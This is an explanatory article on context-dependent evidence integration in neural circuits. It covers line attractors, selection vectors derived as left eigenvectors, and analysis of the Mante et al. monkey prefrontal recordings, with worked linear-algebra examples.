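# Context-dependent integration along line attractors and the role of selection vectors

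## Adding up one stream of evidence while ignoring another

In context-dependent integration, a network receives several streams of evidence, adds up the one that currently matters, and keeps no lasting record of the rest. A separate signal, the context, determines which stream matters. People and animals do this routinely, and artificial neural networks can learn it. Neuroscientists have a long-standing model of how a network could add up evidence, but they disagree about how it selects the relevant stream.

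In the best-known laboratory task, the subject watches a cloud of moving coloured dots. The dots drift mostly left or mostly right, most are red or most are green, and a cue indicates whether to judge the motion or the colour. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaque monkeys to do this and to answer by looking at one of two targets. Suppose leftward motion counts in favour of the left target and red in favour of the right one. If the dots are mostly red and drift mostly left, the monkey should look left under the motion cue and right under the colour cue, so a rule that uses only the dots can't get both trials right.

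Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, give an everyday example. Someone calls your name in a crowded room. The location of the sound matters if you want to turn towards the caller, while the frequencies of that same sound matter if your response depends on who is calling. They built a similar task for rats, using trains of clicks that come from the left or the right and are high or low in pitch.

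The evidence is also noisy, so the network has to add it up instead of relying on one sample. Suppose each momentary sample favours the correct answer by an average amount $\mu$, with independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ samples the total has mean $n\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so the signal-to-noise ratio has grown by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.1 and the noise is Gaussian, one sample favours the correct answer about 54% of the time, and the sum of a hundred samples does so about 84% of the time. But if a small fraction of the stream that the subject should ignore leaks into the total at every moment, that leak also grows in proportion to $n$.

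Adding up evidence over time requires a memory of the running total. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) reports that single neurons integrate their inputs over roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds, whereas a suitably connected circuit can do so for 1 to 100 seconds. The monkeys watched the dots for 750 milliseconds and the rats heard clicks for 1.3 seconds, both longer than the single-neuron range. So the total is probably held in the joint activity of many neurons, and describing that activity requires some terms from dynamical systems theory.

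### State space and recurrent networks

The state space of a population of neurons has one axis per neuron, and the population's activity at any moment is a single point in it. If three neurons fire one, two and zero spikes in a 10-millisecond window, the state is the point (1, 2, 0). As the firing changes, the point traces a path. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, compare this with a pendulum, whose state is its position and velocity. If nothing disturbs the pendulum, its current state completely determines its path, but a push moves it onto a different one. In a neural circuit, the connections govern how the state changes, as the law of motion does for the pendulum, and sensory input acts like the push.

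A direction in state space is a pattern of activity across the population, so signals that are mixed in every neuron can still be separated. Suppose one neuron carries the sum of signals A and B, and another carries their difference. Neither neuron represents A alone, but A moves the population's state along the direction (1, 1) and B moves it along (1, −1), which is perpendicular.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a network whose units feed back on one another, so that its state depends on past inputs as well as present ones. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, write the standard version, in which units have continuous firing rates instead of spikes, as

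$$\frac{dx_j}{dt} = -x_j + \sum_k J_{jk}\, r_k + \sum_m B_{jm}\, u_m, \qquad r_j = h(x_j).$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ (its net input before the nonlinearity $h$), and $r_j$ is its firing rate (the output of $h$). The term $-x_j$ makes each activation decay when nothing sustains it, and time is measured in units of the decay time constant. The matrix $J$ contains the connection weights between units, and $B$ contains the weights on the external inputs $u$. In the dots task, these inputs are the motion evidence, the colour evidence and the context cue.

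Researchers usually start such a network with random connections and let a learning algorithm adjust them until the output is right. The training target specifies what the network should compute but not how, so researchers still have to explain how a trained RNN solves the dots task, as they do for the monkey. The RNN has the advantage that they know every connection.

### Fixed points and the linear approximation

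A fixed point is a state that does not change while the sensory inputs are off. If the whole network obeys $dx/dt = F(x, u)$, where $F$ includes the constant context cue and $u$ now stands for the sensory inputs alone, a fixed point $x^*$ satisfies $F(x^*, 0) = 0$. It is stable if nearby states return to it and unstable if some of them move away. States approach a saddle point along most directions and leave it along a few.

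Sussillo and Barak search for these points by minimising $q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}|F(x)|^2$, which is half the squared speed of the state and is zero only at a fixed point. The search also finds slow points, where the state drifts negligibly during a trial. They tested the method on a 1,000-unit network that they had trained to remember the settings of three two-way switches. The search found 26 fixed points, whose arrangement had emerged during training rather than by design. Eight were stable, one for each combination of settings, and most of the others were saddles. In the transition they examined closely, the state passed from one memory to another by way of a saddle.

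Fixed points are useful because the dynamics close to one are approximately linear. Write $\delta x$ for a small displacement from $x^*$ and expand $F$ to first order, as in any Taylor series:

$$F(x^* + \delta x,\, u) \approx F(x^*, 0) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\,\delta x + \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\,u.$$

The first term on the right is zero by the definition of a fixed point. What remains is the linearised dynamics,

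$$\frac{d\,\delta x}{dt} = M\,\delta x + \mathbf{i}.$$

The matrix $M = \partial F/\partial x$, evaluated at the fixed point, describes how the network moves without input. The vector $\mathbf{i} = (\partial F/\partial u)\,u$ is the effective input, the direction and size of the push that a stimulus gives the network. The approximation drops higher-order terms, so it is accurate only near the fixed point, and a network with many fixed points needs a separate $M$ and $\mathbf{i}$ at each.

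For the RNN above, the entries of $M$ are $-\delta_{jk} + J_{jk}\,h'(x_k^*)$, where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. The slope $h'(x_k^*)$ is the gain of unit $k$ at its operating point $x_k^*$. A context cue is an input that shifts the operating points, which changes the gains and so changes $M$. The network can therefore have different dynamics in the two contexts with the same connections.

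### Eigenvectors and the line attractor

A right eigenvector of $M$ is a vector $v$ that $M$ rescales without turning, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. With the inputs off, a displacement along $v$ keeps its direction and changes in size as $e^{\lambda t}$, so the eigenvalue $\lambda$ acts as a rate. At $\lambda = -1$, the displacement shrinks to 37% of its size in one unit of time. At $\lambda = -0.1$, the same shrinkage takes ten units. At $\lambda = 0$, the displacement stays the same size, and at positive $\lambda$ it grows. A left eigenvector is a vector $w$ that satisfies $w^{T}M = \lambda w^{T}$. Left and right eigenvectors have the same eigenvalues but generally point in different directions.

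Two units are enough to see this. Let both be linear, so that firing rate equals activation. Unit 1 excites itself with weight 1 and also receives input from unit 2 with weight 1. Unit 2 receives nothing from either. Subtracting the decay from the connections gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Eigenvalue | Right eigenvector | Left eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
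| −1 | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |

Any state of the form $(a, 0)$ stays where it is, because unit 1's self-excitation exactly offsets its decay. Any other state returns to that line, but not by the shortest route. For example, $(2, 1) = 3(1, 0) - (1, -1)$. The $(1, -1)$ term decays, so the state settles at $(3, 0)$ rather than at $(2, 0)$, the nearest point on the line. The activity in unit 2 passes into unit 1 before fading.

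These dynamics are non-normal, meaning that the eigenvectors of $M$ are not mutually orthogonal. If $M$ is symmetric, its eigenvectors are orthogonal, the left and right eigenvectors coincide, and the state takes the shortest route to the line attractor. In the supplement to their paper, Pagan and colleagues warn against building intuitions on the symmetric case, since there is no reason to expect an exactly symmetric matrix in trained networks or brains.

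The line of states $(a, 0)$ is a line attractor, a line of fixed points to which nearby states return. A linearised network of any size has a line attractor when one eigenvalue of $M$ is zero and all the others have negative real parts. The right eigenvector with eigenvalue zero points along the line, which in a decision task is the choice axis, $\rho$. The left eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is the selection vector, $s$, which determines how far an input moves the state along the line once the transients have decayed.

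A line attractor can store a number because the state can rest anywhere along it, but the feedback has to match the decay very closely. If unit 1 excited itself with weight 0.9 instead of 1, the zero eigenvalue would become −0.1 and the stored value would decay with a time constant ten times the unit's own. For a unit that decays in 100 milliseconds, that is one second, and holding a value for ten seconds would take a weight of 0.99. With a weight above 1, the value would grow instead of decaying. Khona and Fiete add that the dynamics erase noise that pushes the state off the line, while noise along the line accumulates as drift.

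*How the brain keeps the eyes still* (Seung, 1996) proposed that a line attractor underlies the neural integrator that controls eye position. The eyes stay in place after a brief command moves them, so something must convert that command into a lasting position. Humans can hold their gaze in the dark for about 20 seconds, which lecture notes from UC San Diego put at nearly a hundred times the time constant of a single cell. A network in the brainstem and cerebellum maintains a steady level of activity for each horizontal eye position. Seung reinterpreted existing data as evidence that these steady states form an attracting line of fixed points, and argued that a learning mechanism could tune the positive feedback precisely enough to produce such a line.

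The hypothesis has held up fairly well for the eye-movement circuit. Khona and Fiete report that a brief current injected into one neuron of this circuit leaves no persistent response, and that drugs that weaken the synapses make the whole integrator leaky. Both results are consistent with memory being maintained by the network rather than by individual cells.

In decisions, evidence for one option or the other takes the place of the eye-movement command, and position along the line is the running total. Pagan and colleagues reason that an accumulator has to hold its total when the evidence pauses, so every position along the choice axis should be stable, forming a line. This is an inference from the demands of the task, and a network could do the task with a less exact arrangement. The RNN that Mante and colleagues trained, for example, had a row of separate fixed points, each with one eigenvalue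 close to zero, between two stable end points that represented the two choices.

### Before the integrator or inside it

Nothing so far explains selection. If motion and colour both produce lasting movement along the line, the network will add up both.

One possibility is that the brain selects the relevant evidence before it reaches the integrating circuit. Many studies of attention describe signals from higher areas, including prefrontal cortex, that modulate activity in early sensory areas. In the extreme case, called early gating, these signals block the irrelevant stream entirely. The integrator can then work the same way in both contexts because it receives only the relevant evidence.

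Alternatively, both streams could reach the integrating circuit, with the selection happening there. A pulse of irrelevant evidence would still push the state, but the circuit's dynamics would then return it to its old position on the line, whereas after a relevant pulse they would carry it to a new one. The dynamics around the line must therefore differ between contexts, and a context cue can change them by changing the gains.

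Pagan and colleagues point out that these options have different anatomical consequences. A context-dependent change in the recurrent dynamics has to occur in the deciding region itself, whereas a change in the inputs could originate elsewhere. An input could change with context even if its strength stays the same, by pushing the state in a different direction.

Mante and colleagues concluded from their recordings and their trained network that the recurrent dynamics select the relevant evidence, with the inputs staying much the same and the selection vector changing direction with the context. Alternatively, context could change the inputs. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models of both kinds to recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex, and a model with subtle changes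 to the inputs fitted the data as well as one with changed recurrent dynamics. Pagan and colleagues argue that a network can solve the task with any mixture of the two, and their rats, which all performed well, differed in the mixture they used.

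## What the recordings from monkey frontal cortex showed

If early gating blocked the irrelevant evidence, recordings from the integrating circuit should contain little trace of it. Mante and colleagues tested this in two adult male rhesus macaques, monkey A and monkey F. They recorded in and around the frontal eye field, an area of prefrontal cortex involved in selecting and executing eye movements, directing visual attention, and integrating evidence about where to look.

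### The task and the recordings

The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated the context, which changed only between blocks of trials. After the monkey had held its gaze on that point for 300 milliseconds, a red target and a green target appeared, and they swapped sides at random from trial to trial. The dots came on 350 milliseconds later, so the monkey knew the context well before any evidence arrived. The dots lasted 750 milliseconds. After a random delay of 300 to 1,500 milliseconds, the fixation point vanished and the monkey looked at one of the targets.

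On each trial, motion and colour each took one of three strengths in one of two directions, chosen at random. For monkey A, the fraction of dots moving coherently averaged 5, 15 or 50%, and colour strength averaged 6, 18 or 50%. The experimenters adjusted these values slightly each day to keep performance equal across contexts and sessions. Six motion values, six colour values and two contexts give 72 combinations.

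Monkey A completed 163,187 trials over 80 recording sessions, and monkey F completed 123,550 over 60, or about 28 trials per combination per session. Both animals did the task well, with choices that depended strongly on the relevant evidence and only weakly on the irrelevant evidence.

In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) reanalysed these recordings and described the recording method. The experimenters lowered tungsten electrodes two at a time until they could isolate at least one neuron. They recorded 762 units in monkey A and 640 in monkey F. Of these, 388 were single units, each a well-isolated neuron, and 1,014 were multi-units, which combine spikes from neighbouring cells that the experimenters could not separate.

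Most of these units were recorded in different sessions, so Mante and colleagues built a pseudo-population by combining each unit's average response to each condition as if the units had been recorded simultaneously. The recordings and analysis code are public on the Institute of Neuroinformatics' *Code and Data* page, and several groups have since reanalysed the recordings.

### From hundreds of units to four axes

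Single units were hard to interpret because a typical unit's firing varied with the upcoming choice, the context, the motion and the colour all at once. The firing of a few units varied with only one of these, but those units formed no distinct cluster and were at the edge of a continuum of mixed responses. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, stress that signals can be separable in the population without each having its own class of neurons.

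Mante and colleagues developed targeted dimensionality reduction to find those directions. The method starts from the condition averages, each of which traces a path through state space during the trial.

The next step uses principal component analysis to remove noise. This method finds the direction along which the averages vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Mante and colleagues kept the first 12 components. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), keeping 99% of the variance in averages from 727 of these units took 448 components. Much of the difference is presumably noise, because each average comes from few trials, but discarding the later components also removes any real signal in them.

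Regression then ties directions to task variables. For each unit $i$ and time $t$, the firing rate on trial $k$ is fitted as a weighted sum:

$$r_{i,t}(k) = \beta^{\text{choice}}_{i,t}\,\text{choice}(k) + \beta^{\text{motion}}_{i,t}\,\text{motion}(k) + \beta^{\text{colour}}_{i,t}\,\text{colour}(k) + \beta^{\text{context}}_{i,t}\,\text{context}(k) + \beta^{0}_{i,t}.$$

The coefficient $\beta^{\text{motion}}_{i,t}$ measures how much the unit's rate changes with the motion evidence when the other variables stay the same. The coefficients from all units form a vector, which is a direction in state space. The fit includes error trials and both contexts. On correct trials in the motion context, the motion always favours the chosen target, so those trials alone could hardly separate the effect of motion from that of choice.

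The regression vectors still contain noise and change over time. Mante and colleagues projected them onto the 12 components and, for each variable, kept the vector from the time it was longest. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* applies the same steps to a different task and gives the projection as $\beta^{\text{PCA}} = D\beta$, where the matrix $D$ projects onto the retained components.

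The last step makes the four vectors perpendicular to one another. The choice vector stays unchanged, and the motion axis points along what remains of the motion vector after subtracting its component along the choice vector. Suppose the choice axis is $(1, 0)$ and the motion vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The subtraction leaves $(0, 0.8)$, so the motion axis is $(0, 1)$.

Choice was by far the dominant signal, so without this step a unit that merely reflects the upcoming eye movement could look like one that responds to motion. But the right angles in the published plots therefore come from the procedure, and the data determine only how much motion signal is left after the subtraction. If an input pushes activity directly along the choice axis, that push appears in the plots as choice.

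The red target changed sides between trials, so red dots favoured the left target on some trials and the right target on others. Mante and colleagues coded colour by the side it favoured. Flesch, Mante and colleagues (2023) explain in *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* that this coding assumes the brain converts colour into evidence for a side before adding it up. A monkey could instead add up evidence for red or green and convert the total at the end. The choice of coding matters because a reanalysis of the same recordings that used red versus green reported that irrelevant signals were suppressed.

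The resulting paths were very reproducible. When Mante and colleagues randomly split the trials in half and ran the whole analysis on each half, the paths from one half explained on average 94% of the variance in the other, in both monkeys. To check whether fixing each axis at a single moment had distorted the time courses, they also re-estimated the motion, colour and context axes at every time point. The variance explained hardly changed.

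### How the population moved

While the dots were on screen, activity started from a common baseline and moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two choices. The axis was the same in both contexts. Earlier studies of motion discrimination had found similar signals that predicted the choice and interpreted them as approximate integration of the evidence.

The paths curved, however, because motion evidence pushed activity away from the choice axis along the motion axis, and colour evidence pushed it away along the colour axis. Stronger evidence produced a larger arc, and evidence for the opposite target produced an arc on the opposite side. By the time the dots disappeared, activity had returned almost to the choice axis but remained displaced along it. Mante and colleagues therefore interpreted the arcs as momentary evidence and the position along the choice axis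 as the running total.

Error trials are consistent with this interpretation. Only the weakest stimuli produced enough errors to analyse. On these error trials, the arc pointed towards the target the monkey wrongly chose, but it was smaller than on correct trials. For monkey A, Aoi and colleagues could also decode the correct context from the population on error trials, so this monkey seems to have mostly misperceived the relevant evidence rather than used the wrong kind. Monkey F's errors are harder to interpret because the decoded evidence was close to zero and the choice signal was sometimes present from the start, as if the animal had guessed.

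The return of the arcs is less clear than it first appeared. Aoi and colleagues used a method that allows each variable several dimensions instead of one, and found that every variable needed at least two, or at least three in monkey A. Activity first moved out along a single direction, which closely matched the original axis, and then rotated into others, so motion and colour information persisted after the signal on the original axis had faded. They think the mechanism proposed in 2013 is consistent with the early phase but cannot explain the rotation by itself.

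They could also decode the choice with better than 95% accuracy 300 to 350 milliseconds after the dots came on, around the time that the choice signal began to rotate. If the monkeys had usually decided by then, integration lasted less than half of the 750 milliseconds, and the later part of each path reflects something else, perhaps preparation of the eye movement. The decoding used artificial trials assembled from separate sessions, so it can't show when the monkey decided on any actual trial.

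The comparison between contexts matters most for the question of selection. Mante and colleagues estimated the choice, motion and colour axes separately in each context and found that the two sets spanned largely the same subspace, so one set was enough for both. The inputs were also similar in size across contexts. Motion produced nearly as large an arc when the monkey was judging colour as when it was judging motion, and in monkey A the same held for colour. The irrelevant input was somewhat weaker, which agrees with the slight bias towards zero that Aoi and colleagues later found when they decoded irrelevant evidence.

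Paths from the two contexts did, however, run through separate regions of state space. They were displaced from each other along the context axis, most strongly early in the dots period. A shift in operating points can change the gains, so this displacement could change the recurrent dynamics between contexts, although a population could also carry a context signal that had no such effect.

### Three explanations that did not fit

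In the simplest account of integration, an input moves the running total by its projection onto the choice axis, $\rho\cdot\mathbf{i}$, where $\mathbf{i}$ is the input and $\rho$ is a unit vector along the axis. An input can then count in one context and not in the other only if this projection changes between contexts. The input could shrink, the input could change direction, or the choice axis could change direction. Mante and colleagues compared all three possibilities with the data.

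Early selection, also called early gating, is the hypothesis that an irrelevant input is weakened before it reaches prefrontal cortex. It predicts that an irrelevant input has no effect on prefrontal activity. It also predicts that a relevant input pushes activity straight along the choice axis, as standard models of integration assume, so the paths for strong and weak evidence overlap and differ only in speed. The recordings contradict both predictions. Irrelevant inputs produced clear arcs, and relevant inputs pushed activity well off the choice axis.

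Irrelevant inputs were slightly weaker than relevant ones, as partial early selection would predict, but this difference does not explain why they had so little influence on choices. Mante and colleagues compared strong motion in the colour context, where motion was irrelevant, with medium-strength motion in the motion context. The strong irrelevant motion deflected activity further along the motion axis, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choices, while the medium relevant motion had a large one. The same comparison for colour gave the same result.

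This is strong evidence against a filter that weakens the signal on the motion axis. It is weaker evidence against a change in some other direction, which the comparison doesn't measure. The linear models that Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted to these data leave such a change possible. Some evidence against a filter also comes from outside prefrontal cortex. Mante and colleagues recorded in monkey A's middle temporal area, which carries motion signals, and found no consistent change in firing rates with context, though they did not publish those recordings. Two earlier studies with similar tasks also found none in the relevant sensory areas.

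If the input direction rotates between contexts instead, the motion input should lie along the choice axis in the motion context and perpendicular to it in the colour context. If the choice axis rotates, it should align with the motion input in the motion context and with the colour input in the colour context. Either rotation would also appear in single neurons as a complicated interaction between context and the other variables. But Mante and colleagues estimated the axes separately in each context and found them nearly the same, which gives little support to either rotation, let alone one large enough to switch an input on and off.

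Mante and colleagues tested whether targeted dimensionality reduction would produce arcs and stable axes whatever the underlying mechanism. They simulated a population of units for each of the three rejected explanations, and a fourth population built to mimic the recordings, and ran the same analysis on all of them. The four sets of paths were clearly different, and each matched the expected pattern. So the method could have detected any of the three mechanisms, at least in the simple form they simulated.

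Mante et al. (2013) concluded that the data from monkey A exclude any model in which an input's overlap with the choice axis determines how much it influences the choice. Some other mechanism had to let the same input move activity along that axis in one context but not in the other, so they trained a recurrent network on the task to look for it.

### Monkey F's colour signal and the limits of averages

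The case is complete only for monkey A. Monkey F's motion signals behaved the same way, and its two contexts were also separated along a context axis, but its colour signal was ambiguous. The regression vectors for colour and choice were strongly correlated, so little of the colour signal remained after the choice component was subtracted. Early selection predicts roughly this result, because relevant colour would push activity directly along the choice axis. But a weak colour signal did appear on the colour axis in both contexts. Mante and colleagues said they could neither accept nor reject early selection for monkey F's colour input.

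Monkey F may have found colour harder to judge. Aoi and colleagues note that its choices in the colour context depended less steeply on the strength of the evidence, that irrelevant motion distracted it more than it distracted monkey A, and that they could decode colour less accurately from its neurons. They treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments. Alternatively, the two animals may have solved the colour task differently, and two animals are too few to show which pattern is typical.

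Activity also tended to drift along the choice axis regardless of the evidence, towards the target that the recorded neurons preferred. This drift was weak in monkey A and stronger in monkey F, where Mante and colleagues subtracted the average path across conditions to make the other effects visible. It reflected a general rise in firing rates while the dots were on screen. Mante and colleagues suggest that it is an urgency signal, which pushes the monkey to complete its decision before the dots disappear.

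Because the pseudo-population combines units recorded in different sessions, it doesn't capture the population's state on any single trial or the fluctuations that units share from trial to trial. Averaging across trials can also make abrupt changes look gradual. If activity jumped from one state to another at a different time on each trial, the average would still rise smoothly. The gradual movement along the choice axis is therefore consistent with a line attractor, but it doesn't establish that the population integrates gradually on individual trials.

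## How a left eigenvector decides which input is integrated

A mechanism that explains the recordings must let the same motion input move activity along the same choice axis in one context but not in the other. A linear system with a line attractor can do this, because an input's lasting effect depends both on how the input first pushes activity and on how the network relaxes afterwards. The dot product $s\cdot\mathbf{i}$ of the selection vector and the effective input combines both factors in a single number.

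The derivation is older than the dots task. Pagan and colleagues give it in full in their supplement and credit it to Seung, to Mante and colleagues, and to introductory textbooks. It applies to any system that obeys a first-order differential equation, not only to neural networks.

### From a pulse to a lasting displacement

Write $r$ for the displacement of the state from a fixed point on the line. With the inputs off, $dr/dt = Mr$. Let $v_0 = \rho, v_1, v_2, \dots$ be the right eigenvectors of $M$, each of length 1, with eigenvalues $\lambda_0 = 0, \lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ If they span the space, every displacement is a unique combination of them:

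$$r = e_0\,\rho + e_1 v_1 + e_2 v_2 + \dots$$

The numbers $e_j$ are the eigencoordinates of $r$. With the eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, this equation becomes $r = Ve$, so $e = V^{-1}r$. Since $M$ only rescales each eigenvector, the eigencoordinates evolve independently of one another:

$$e_j(t) = e_j(0)\,e^{\lambda_j t}.$$

A brief pulse at time zero puts the state at $r(0) = \mathbf{i}$, with eigencoordinates $V^{-1}\mathbf{i}$. On a line attractor every eigenvalue except $\lambda_0$ has a negative real part, so every eigencoordinate except $e_0$ decays to zero. The state comes to rest at $e_0(0)\,\rho$.

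The value of $e_0(0)$ is the first row of $V^{-1}$ multiplied by $\mathbf{i}$. That row is the selection vector. To check that it is a left eigenvector, collect the eigenvalues in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, so that $MV = V\Lambda$ and therefore $V^{-1}M = \Lambda V^{-1}$. The first row of this equation is $s^{T}M = 0$. The full path after the pulse is

$$r(t) = (s\cdot\mathbf{i})\,\rho + \sum_{j>0} e_j(0)\,e^{\lambda_j t}\,v_j \;\longrightarrow\; (s\cdot\mathbf{i})\,\rho.$$

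In the earlier two-unit network, $s$ was $(1, 1)$ and the state $(2, 1)$ settled at $(3, 0)$, as the rule predicts.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) uses the same decomposition and notes that the right eigenvectors need not be orthogonal. The derivation therefore needs the inverse of $V$ rather than its transpose.

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applies the rule outside decision tasks, to a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative. The product of the left eigenvector and a word's effective input was close to zero for neutral words, and larger in magnitude, with opposite signs, for positive and negative words.

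### Why relaxation is orthogonal to the selection vector

A quicker route to the same result is to multiply the linearised dynamics, $dr/dt = Mr + \mathbf{i}(t)$, by $s^{T}$ from the left. Because $s^{T}M = 0$, the recurrent term drops out:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(s\cdot r) = s\cdot\mathbf{i}(t).$$

With the inputs off, $s\cdot r$ is constant, so the state's velocity is orthogonal to $s$ throughout the relaxation. In three dimensions, the state may curve or spiral, but it stays in a plane perpendicular to $s$ and stops where that plane crosses the line attractor. Any two pulses that move the state into the same plane therefore lead to the same endpoint.

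While the inputs are on, $s\cdot r$ is the exact running total of $s\cdot\mathbf{i}$, even before the transients have decayed. If $s\cdot\mathbf{i}$ is zero for the irrelevant stream, nothing from that stream accumulates. If $s\cdot\mathbf{i}$ is 0.1 per pulse, a hundred pulses in the same direction shift the total by 10.

The length of $s$ follows from $V^{-1}V = I$. The first row of $V^{-1}$ times the first column of $V$ must equal 1, so

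$$s\cdot\rho = 1.$$

This makes sense, because a pulse that pushes the state one unit along the line leaves it at another fixed point, where it stays. Since $\rho$ has length 1, the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors satisfies $|s|\cos\theta = 1$, or

$$|s| = \frac{1}{\cos\theta}.$$

The selection vector has length 1 when it is parallel to the choice axis and length 2 when it is 60° away, and it can never be perpendicular to the axis. Pagan and colleagues stress that these are the only constraints between the two vectors. One choice axis is compatible with many selection vectors, so $s$ can change direction between contexts while $\rho$ stays fixed.

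It also follows that the part of $s$ parallel to the choice axis is $\rho$ itself. Writing $s_\perp$ for the remainder gives

$$s\cdot\mathbf{i} = \rho\cdot\mathbf{i} + s_\perp\cdot\mathbf{i}.$$

The first term is the movement along the choice axis immediately after the pulse. The second is the movement that relaxation adds or subtracts. If $\rho$ is the same in both contexts, any change in $s$ must be a change in $s_\perp$.

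The network also accumulates noise along $s$, and it accumulates more when $s$ is longer. If every unit receives independent noise of equal strength, the variance of the total grows at a rate proportional to $|s|^2$. When $s$ and $\rho$ are 60° apart, it grows four times as fast as when they are parallel. Tilting $s$ away from $\rho$ helps only if it increases the effect of the relevant input enough to compensate, or cancels an irrelevant input that would do more harm than the extra noise.

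### A worked example in three dimensions

Let the state be $(x, y, z)$, with the choice axis $\rho = (1, 0, 0)$. A motion pulse is $(1, 1, 0)$ and a colour pulse is $(1, 0, 1)$, so both move the state one unit along the choice axis. The motion pulse also adds one unit to $y$, and the colour pulse adds one to $z$. These additions decay with a time constant of 1. Until they decay, they affect $x$, and the context determines the sign of that effect.

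In the motion context the dynamics are

$$x' = y - z,\qquad y' = -y,\qquad z' = -z,$$

and in the colour context they are

$$x' = -y + z,\qquad y' = -y,\qquad z' = -z.$$

The corresponding matrices are

$$M_{\text{motion}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1\\ 0 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_{\text{colour}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & 1\\ 0 & -1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column of each is zero, so $M\rho = 0$ and the $x$ axis is a line attractor in both contexts. The selection vector is $s = (1, 1, -1)$ in the motion context. Multiplying it into the rows of $M_{\text{motion}}$ gives

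$$s^{T}M = (0, 1, -1) + (0, -1, 0) - (0, 0, -1) = (0, 0, 0).$$

In the colour context $s = (1, -1, 1)$, and

$$s^{T}M = (0, -1, 1) - (0, -1, 0) + (0, 0, -1) = (0, 0, 0).$$

Both selection vectors satisfy $s\cdot\rho = 1$, have length $\sqrt{3}$, and lie about 55° from the choice axis. The selection vector rotates by about 109° between contexts, while the choice axis and both inputs stay the same.

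After a motion pulse in the motion context, the state relaxes with $y = e^{-t}$ and $z = 0$, so $x' = e^{-t}$. Starting from $x = 1$, this gives $x(t) = 2 - e^{-t}$. A colour pulse in the same context gives $z = e^{-t}$ and $y = 0$, so $x' = -e^{-t}$ and $x(t) = e^{-t}$. In the colour context, the two results are swapped.

| Context | Pulse | $x(t)$ | Just after the pulse | Final value, $s\cdot\mathbf{i}$ |
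|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Motion | $2 - e^{-t}$ | 1 | 2 |
| Motion | Colour | $e^{-t}$ | 1 | 0 |
| Colour | Motion | $e^{-t}$ | 1 | 0 |
| Colour | Colour | $2 - e^{-t}$ | 1 | 2 |

At first, a relevant pulse and an irrelevant one produce the same position along the choice axis. After one time constant, the position is 1.63 for the relevant pulse and 0.37 for the irrelevant one, and after three time constants, it is 1.95 and 0.05.

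In the motion context, the irrelevant colour pulse $(1, 0, 1)$ disappears because it is a right eigenvector with eigenvalue −1. It has no component that persists, so the state decays straight back to its starting point. The motion pulse is $2\rho - (1, -1, 0)$, where $(1, -1, 0)$ is another right eigenvector with eigenvalue −1. The $(1, -1, 0)$ component decays and leaves $2\rho$.

The monkeys saw continuous evidence rather than single pulses. Suppose colour evidence arrives at a steady rate $c$ in the motion context. Then $z$ rises to $c$ and stays there. $x$ does the same, because the new evidence then increases $x$ exactly as fast as $z$ decreases it. When the evidence stops, both return to zero. Motion evidence at the same rate also holds $y$ near $c$, but $x$ keeps growing, eventually at a rate of $2c$. An irrelevant input can therefore deflect activity for as long as it lasts without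 adding to the total. This is consistent with the large arcs that irrelevant evidence produced in the recordings.

### Why overlap with the choice axis does not predict the effect

The overlap $\rho\cdot\mathbf{i}$ is 1 for all four combinations in the worked example, but the final effect is 2 for two of them and 0 for the others. Pagan and colleagues give an example in which the overlap varies and the effect stays the same. A pulse $\mathbf{i} = (1, 0.8)$ arrives in a system with $\rho = (1, 0)$ and $s = (1, -1)$. The pulse moves the state by 1 along the line, and relaxation then moves it back by 0.8, leaving 0.2. They then turn the line almost parallel to the pulse, where the initial movement is 1.27, and almost perpendicular to the pulse, where it is 0.14. With a suitable selection vector in each case, the state still ends 0.2 along the line.

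The size of a pulse also does not predict its effect. In the two-unit network, where $s = (1, 1)$, a pulse of $(3, -3)$ leaves no lasting displacement, while a smaller pulse of $(0.5, 0.5)$ leaves a displacement of 1. Strong irrelevant motion could therefore deflect the monkeys' prefrontal activity a long way and still hardly affect their choices.

This mechanism requires the dynamics to be non-normal. A matrix is normal if it commutes with its transpose, $MM^{T} = M^{T}M$, as every symmetric matrix does. For a normal matrix, $|M^{T}v| = |Mv|$ for every vector $v$, so $M\rho = 0$ implies $M^{T}\rho = 0$. The choice axis $\rho$ is then also a left eigenvector, and the condition $s\cdot\rho = 1$ gives $s = \rho$.

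When $s = \rho$, the final displacement is the overlap $\rho\cdot\mathbf{i}$. Relaxation is perpendicular to the line, so it cannot enhance a relevant pulse or reverse an irrelevant one. The three explanations that Mante and colleagues rejected are based on this simple account of integration.

The mechanism requires non-normality, but it also requires the choice axis to be non-orthogonal to at least one of the decaying eigenvectors. If the decaying eigenvectors are non-orthogonal only to one another, $s$ still equals $\rho$. Similarly, *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) shows that non-normal connectivity is necessary but not sufficient for a brief input to produce activity that grows before it decays.

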